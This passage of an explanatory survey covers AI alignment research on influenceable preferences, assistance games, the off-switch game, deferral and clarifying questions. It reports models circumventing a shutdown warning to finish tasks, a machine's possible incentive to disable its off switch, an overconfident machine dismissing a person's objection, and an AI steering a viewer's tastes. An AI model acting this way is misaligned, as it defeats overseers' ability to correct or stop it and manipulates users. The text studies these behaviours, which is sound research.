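An AI that maximises her daily enjoyment will choose gossip. So will an AI that aims for her to say she is satisfied at the end, and she will say so sincerely. Asking for her reflective judgment doesn't help here, because the AI has changed her by the time she gives it.

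Scoring by the tastes she starts with would prevent this, but it would also prevent changes people are later glad of. Under this rule, a tutor would never assign poetry to a fifteen-year-old who finds it dull. And if the viewer came to love gossip through a friend, the AI would keep showing her documentaries she no longer enjoyed.

The AI could instead act only when all the selves she might become would agree. In the example, the documentary lover would object to gossip (10 units against 60) and the gossip lover would object to documentaries (20 against 90), so the AI could choose neither. With more possible selves, at least one would nearly always object. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight plausible definitions of alignment and finds that each either can fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical.

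People sometimes want an AI to change what they want. A smoker who asks for help losing her craving has approved the change in advance, while the viewer never approved of her new taste for gossip. Requiring advance approval would allow the first change and rule out the second. But it would also stop the tutor from assigning poetry to a student who didn't yet want to like it, unless the student had agreed to let the tutor decide.

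## How should an AI act while it is unsure what someone wants?

An assistant usually has to do something before it knows what a person wants. It can act on its best guess, ask, or leave the decision to the person. A person who knows the assistant is trying to learn what they want may also behave differently to help it.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the situation as a game played by a person and a machine. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. The person knows the reward function, while the machine has only a prior over it. At each step, both see the state of the world and what the other does. Both receive the same score, which depends on the person's reward function. This turns Russell's three principles into a mathematical problem, since the machine can score well only by serving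 preferences it has to learn.

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that people act as they would if nobody were watching. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher would also show the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

In one example from the paper, a woman and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot knows only that θ is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. She first makes two items in any combination, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

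Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth only 1, but the robot infers that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

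Her best plan is to make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the joint score only from 69 to about 69.3, because it helps only when she has almost no preference.

A person's teaching can matter more when a robot has more to learn about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a person steering a robot around a grid where some areas were worth more than others. In one case, a person who considered only her immediate reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other areas. A person who chose an instructive route visited both high-reward areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot had significantly lower regret after instructive routes.

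The robot also had to assume a suitable β. If it assumed random behaviour, it learned nothing from the route. If it assumed nearly perfect behaviour, too many reward functions predicted the same route.

Finding the best pair of policies for the person and the robot takes a lot of computation. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced this computation by an exponential factor, which let them solve larger games. In their solutions, the person acted to teach the robot what she wanted, the robot interpreted her actions as teaching, and she ended up better off.

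### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

This benefit depends on the robot being right that someone is teaching it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, consider a robot that may use the pavement and watches a person to find out whether it may also cross the grass. If the grass is allowed, someone just walking somewhere crosses it half the time, while someone trying to teach the robot always crosses it to show that it is allowed.

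Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that crossing the grass is allowed, and the person stays on the pavement. If the robot assumes that she is just walking, that probability falls to one third. If it assumes that she is teaching, the probability falls to zero, because a teacher would have crossed the grass if that were allowed.

Suppose that crossing the grass gains 4 units if it is allowed and loses 1 if it isn't, while taking the pavement is worth 0 (these payoffs are invented). A robot that assumes the person was walking as usual always crosses, since even a one-third chance that crossing is allowed makes it worth 0.67 on average. A robot that assumes the person was teaching crosses only if the person did. The table shows the average result.

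| What the person is doing | Robot assumes ordinary walking | Robot assumes teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Just walking | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Teaching | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The worst result comes from mistaking ordinary walking for teaching. Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game with a shared score, this mistake is at least as bad as overlooking real teaching. They assume that the robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects, and that teaching works at least as well as ordinary behaviour with a robot that doesn't expect to be taught. A robot may still do well to expect teaching if teaching is common enough, which in the table means more than half of the time.

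Data from real people were less encouraging. Sixty people moved around grids with three colours of tile, each of which was either safe or cost two points per step. Some knew that another person would learn from their route and that they would earn a bonus for that person's points. As the theorem predicts, a robot made less accurate inferences when it mistook ordinary behaviour for teaching than when it overlooked teaching. But even when people were trying to teach, a robot that expected teaching did slightly worse than one that didn't, although this difference was not statistically significant.

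One reason is that some people in the teaching group apparently didn't teach. The teaching model fit only 70% of them better than the model of ordinary behaviour did. In simulations, this mixture lowered the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching by about ten percentage points, to 90%, and hardly affected the other robot. That drop was too small to explain the results, so people must have departed from the model in other ways. A mixed model predicted people's routes much better, but it didn't help the robot infer which tiles were safe.

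### Acting or deferring

A machine that can propose an action and wait for a response doesn't have to rely on people choosing to teach it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a machine that can act at once, do nothing, or tell a person what it plans and let her allow or stop it. If it acts at once, she doesn't get the chance to switch it off first.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise.

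- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Deferring to someone who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she stops the action whenever it would be bad for her.
- Deferring to someone who errs with probability e is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Deferring is therefore better than acting when e is below 0.4. If the machine is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, so deferring is better only when e is below 0.05. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the machine should defer if the person is less likely than the machine to be wrong.

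A larger possible loss favours deferring. If the machine is 95% sure but a mistake would cost 100 instead of 10, acting is worth 4.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 14.5e. Deferring is now better when e is below about 0.34.

An overconfident machine will defer too rarely. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −10, and no action 0. The machine estimates a 95% chance that its proposed action is good, but such actions are good only 60% of the time, and the person reviewing them makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. The machine calculates an average value of 9 for acting and 8.5 for deferring, so it acts. The true averages are 2 for acting and 5 for deferring.

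Her objections may not stop it either. If she says no, the machine's probability that the action is good falls from 95% to 68%, so it still expects the action to help her and treats her objection as a mistake. If it had started from the correct 60%, the same objection would have lowered the probability to 14%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a machine will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident. In their simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many possible actions.

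A machine should not always defer to people. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child is unlikely to use the switch well.

Uncertainty gives the machine a reason to defer only if the person's response gives it information about what she wants. If the machine treated her pressing the switch as a random event, it would gain nothing by waiting, however unsure it was. The game also makes her response the only source of further information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there were another source, the machine might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide for itself.

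### Why a single best guess is not enough

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) rework the game so that the machine learns from choices the person has already made. They prove that if she is perfectly rational and communicating has no downside, deferring is never worse than acting or doing nothing. If she is boundedly rational, making errors because her time and abilities are limited, deferring is never the best option for a machine that is certain of her preferences. A machine must therefore represent its uncertainty about them to stay under her supervision.

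The earlier calculation shows why. A machine that relies on a single best guess acts as if it were 100% sure. If it guesses that the action is worth 10, deferring is worth 10 − 10e, where e is the chance that she errs. Even a small chance of error is then a reason not to defer. A machine needs to represent its uncertainty to avoid this, but that isn't enough, since one that is 95% sure will still bypass someone who errs 10% of the time.

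Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned from 30 noisy choices. The version that kept only its best guess never deferred. Three versions that kept a range of possible values sometimes deferred, and they made similar decisions even though some used cruder approximations. A standard reward model for a chatbot is like the first version, because it gives each answer a single score.

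The paper also discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models had several tasks and received a warning that they would shut down partway through. Some models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented the shutdown to finish their tasks. A model might do this simply because its training rewarded finishing tasks, so the result doesn't show that these models were overconfident about what people wanted.

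For shutdown commands, Benavoli and colleagues propose a strict order of priority. The machine first checks which actions obey the command and uses the value of its task only to choose among those, so no amount of useful work can outweigh the command. They acknowledge that this is harder to apply to vaguer rules or uncertain outcomes. A car that gave "do not kill" strict priority might never drive anywhere, because every trip carries some risk of killing someone.

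### Options that a person cannot rank

A person can look unreliable without making a mistake. Suppose a woman has to choose between two flats. Flat A scores 8 for quiet and 3 for closeness to her friends, while flat B scores 4 and 6. Neither is better on both counts, and she has not settled how much quiet she would give up to live closer to her friends.

If someone forces her to choose, she puts a weight of between 0.3 and 0.6 on quiet, depending on the day, and the rest on company. She picks flat A whenever the weight on quiet is above 3/7, or about 0.43. If every weight in the range is equally likely, she picks flat A 57% of the time.

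A person choosing between two flats may well want to make the decision herself if it means giving up either four units of quiet or three units of company. An observer who assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 will infer that flat A is worth only 0.3 units more to her, and an assistant that looks only at this small difference might conclude that it may as well choose for her.

Benavoli and colleagues show that a fully rational person who has to choose between options she can't rank will look boundedly rational to the machine. A machine that keeps only its best guess about what she wants will then have no reason to defer to her. They argue that the usual way of training language models has this flaw, because annotators have to pick one of two answers even if they can't rank them.

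Other choices could show that she isn't just choosing noisily. If a third flat beat flat A by 0.2 on both counts, she would choose it every time, since there is no trade-off. A noisy chooser with β = 1 would choose it only 55% of the time.

A more direct remedy is to let people say that they can't rank the options. The machine then learns a separate value for each thing they care about. If the person is rational, no other action is better on every count than deferring to them. This guarantee is weaker than the original one, because another action may still be better on some counts and worse on others, and the machine then can't rank its own options.

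### Choosing a question

Deferring leaves the decision to the person, but a machine that asks a question can still decide for itself after hearing the answer. One way to choose between questions is by their expected information:

expected information = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is 1 bit for two equally likely possibilities and 0 when the machine is certain.

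Suppose an assistant is booking a train for someone, and there is a 40% chance that she mainly wants the lowest price, a 30% chance the shortest journey, a 20% chance the fewest changes and a 10% chance the best view. If she answers reliably, asking whether the view matters most gives 0.47 bits of information on average, while asking whether price matters most gives 0.97. A yes-or-no question can give at most 1 bit on average, which it does when it divides the probability in half.

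Unreliable answers give less information. If a person answers wrongly 10% of the time, a question that divides the probability in half gives 0.53 bits, and if she answers at random it gives none. So a good question has an answer that the machine can't predict but the person can easily give.

An informative answer is not useful if it won't change what the assistant does. If the fastest train also has the fewest changes, the assistant has no reason to ask whether she cares more about speed or changes. Or suppose the machine is 95% sure that its action would be good, and it asks someone who errs 10% of the time. Her answer gives 0.12 bits on average, but the machine will go ahead whatever she says. If the machine is only 60% sure, her answer is worth 3 units, because a no will stop it.

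Asking is worthwhile only if this gain is greater than the loss of her time and patience. If that loss is 1 unit, the machine in this example should ask only when it is between 20% and 80% sure that the action is good. If the action could gain or lose only 1 unit, the machine should never ask.

A question can still be worth asking if the answer will help with many later decisions. Knowing that she likes cheap trains might gain only 0.3 units per booking, but that adds up to 6 units over 20 bookings.

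A machine with no uncertainty will never consult a person if doing so carries any penalty, even if the person is perfectly rational. Benavoli and colleagues therefore advise people who want to keep supervising the machine not to penalise it for sending messages. They also describe a "corporate" strategy that leads to too many messages, in which the machine suggests whatever the person is most likely to accept instead of what would help her most. The name refers to companies that charge by use, which earn more when people interact with the system often.

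### Helping someone build a house

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very simple settings, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person can see a plan of the house, but the assistant can see only what the person does. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

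An assistant trained with a standard learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because its changes early in training were usually wrong. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. In training, a search program uses these predictions to compare possible actions, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero searches through moves.

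The table shows results with a simulated person. The first two assistants imitate the early stages of chatbot training.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict people's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Then trained to imitate an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

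The comparison may be unfair to the assistant that imitated an expert, because it learned from only nine recorded building sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, which is difficult to apply to this game.

Real players also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections, such as when it built the walls too high, the player broke one of the extra blocks, and it removed the others. Acting on a guess makes sense here because a misplaced block is easy to remove.

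The assistant's success depended on a realistic model of how people choose. Simulated people trained only to maximise reward built much faster than real players and were poor predictors of those players' actions. The best assistants were generally trained with simulated people that combined planning with imitation of five real players.

Even so, the players had a plan in front of them and knew exactly what they wanted, which people often don't. The assistant also could not ask questions in words.

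Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages chatbots from asking clarifying questions. It rewards single responses that annotators rate highly, while a question may help only later in the conversation. They propose training chatbots in an assistance game instead. One language model would play a user with a task that the chatbot can't see, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the chatbot had completed it. They have not yet tested this.

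A test of such a chatbot should count unnecessary questions as well as wrong guesses. Suppose that 30 of 100 requests are ambiguous, and that the chatbot guesses wrong on half of those if it doesn't ask. If a wrong guess is five times as bad for the user as a question, the test could give 5 penalty points for each wrong guess and 1 for each question. A chatbot that never asks would then get 75 points, one that always asks would get 100, and one that asks only when the request is ambiguous would get 30.
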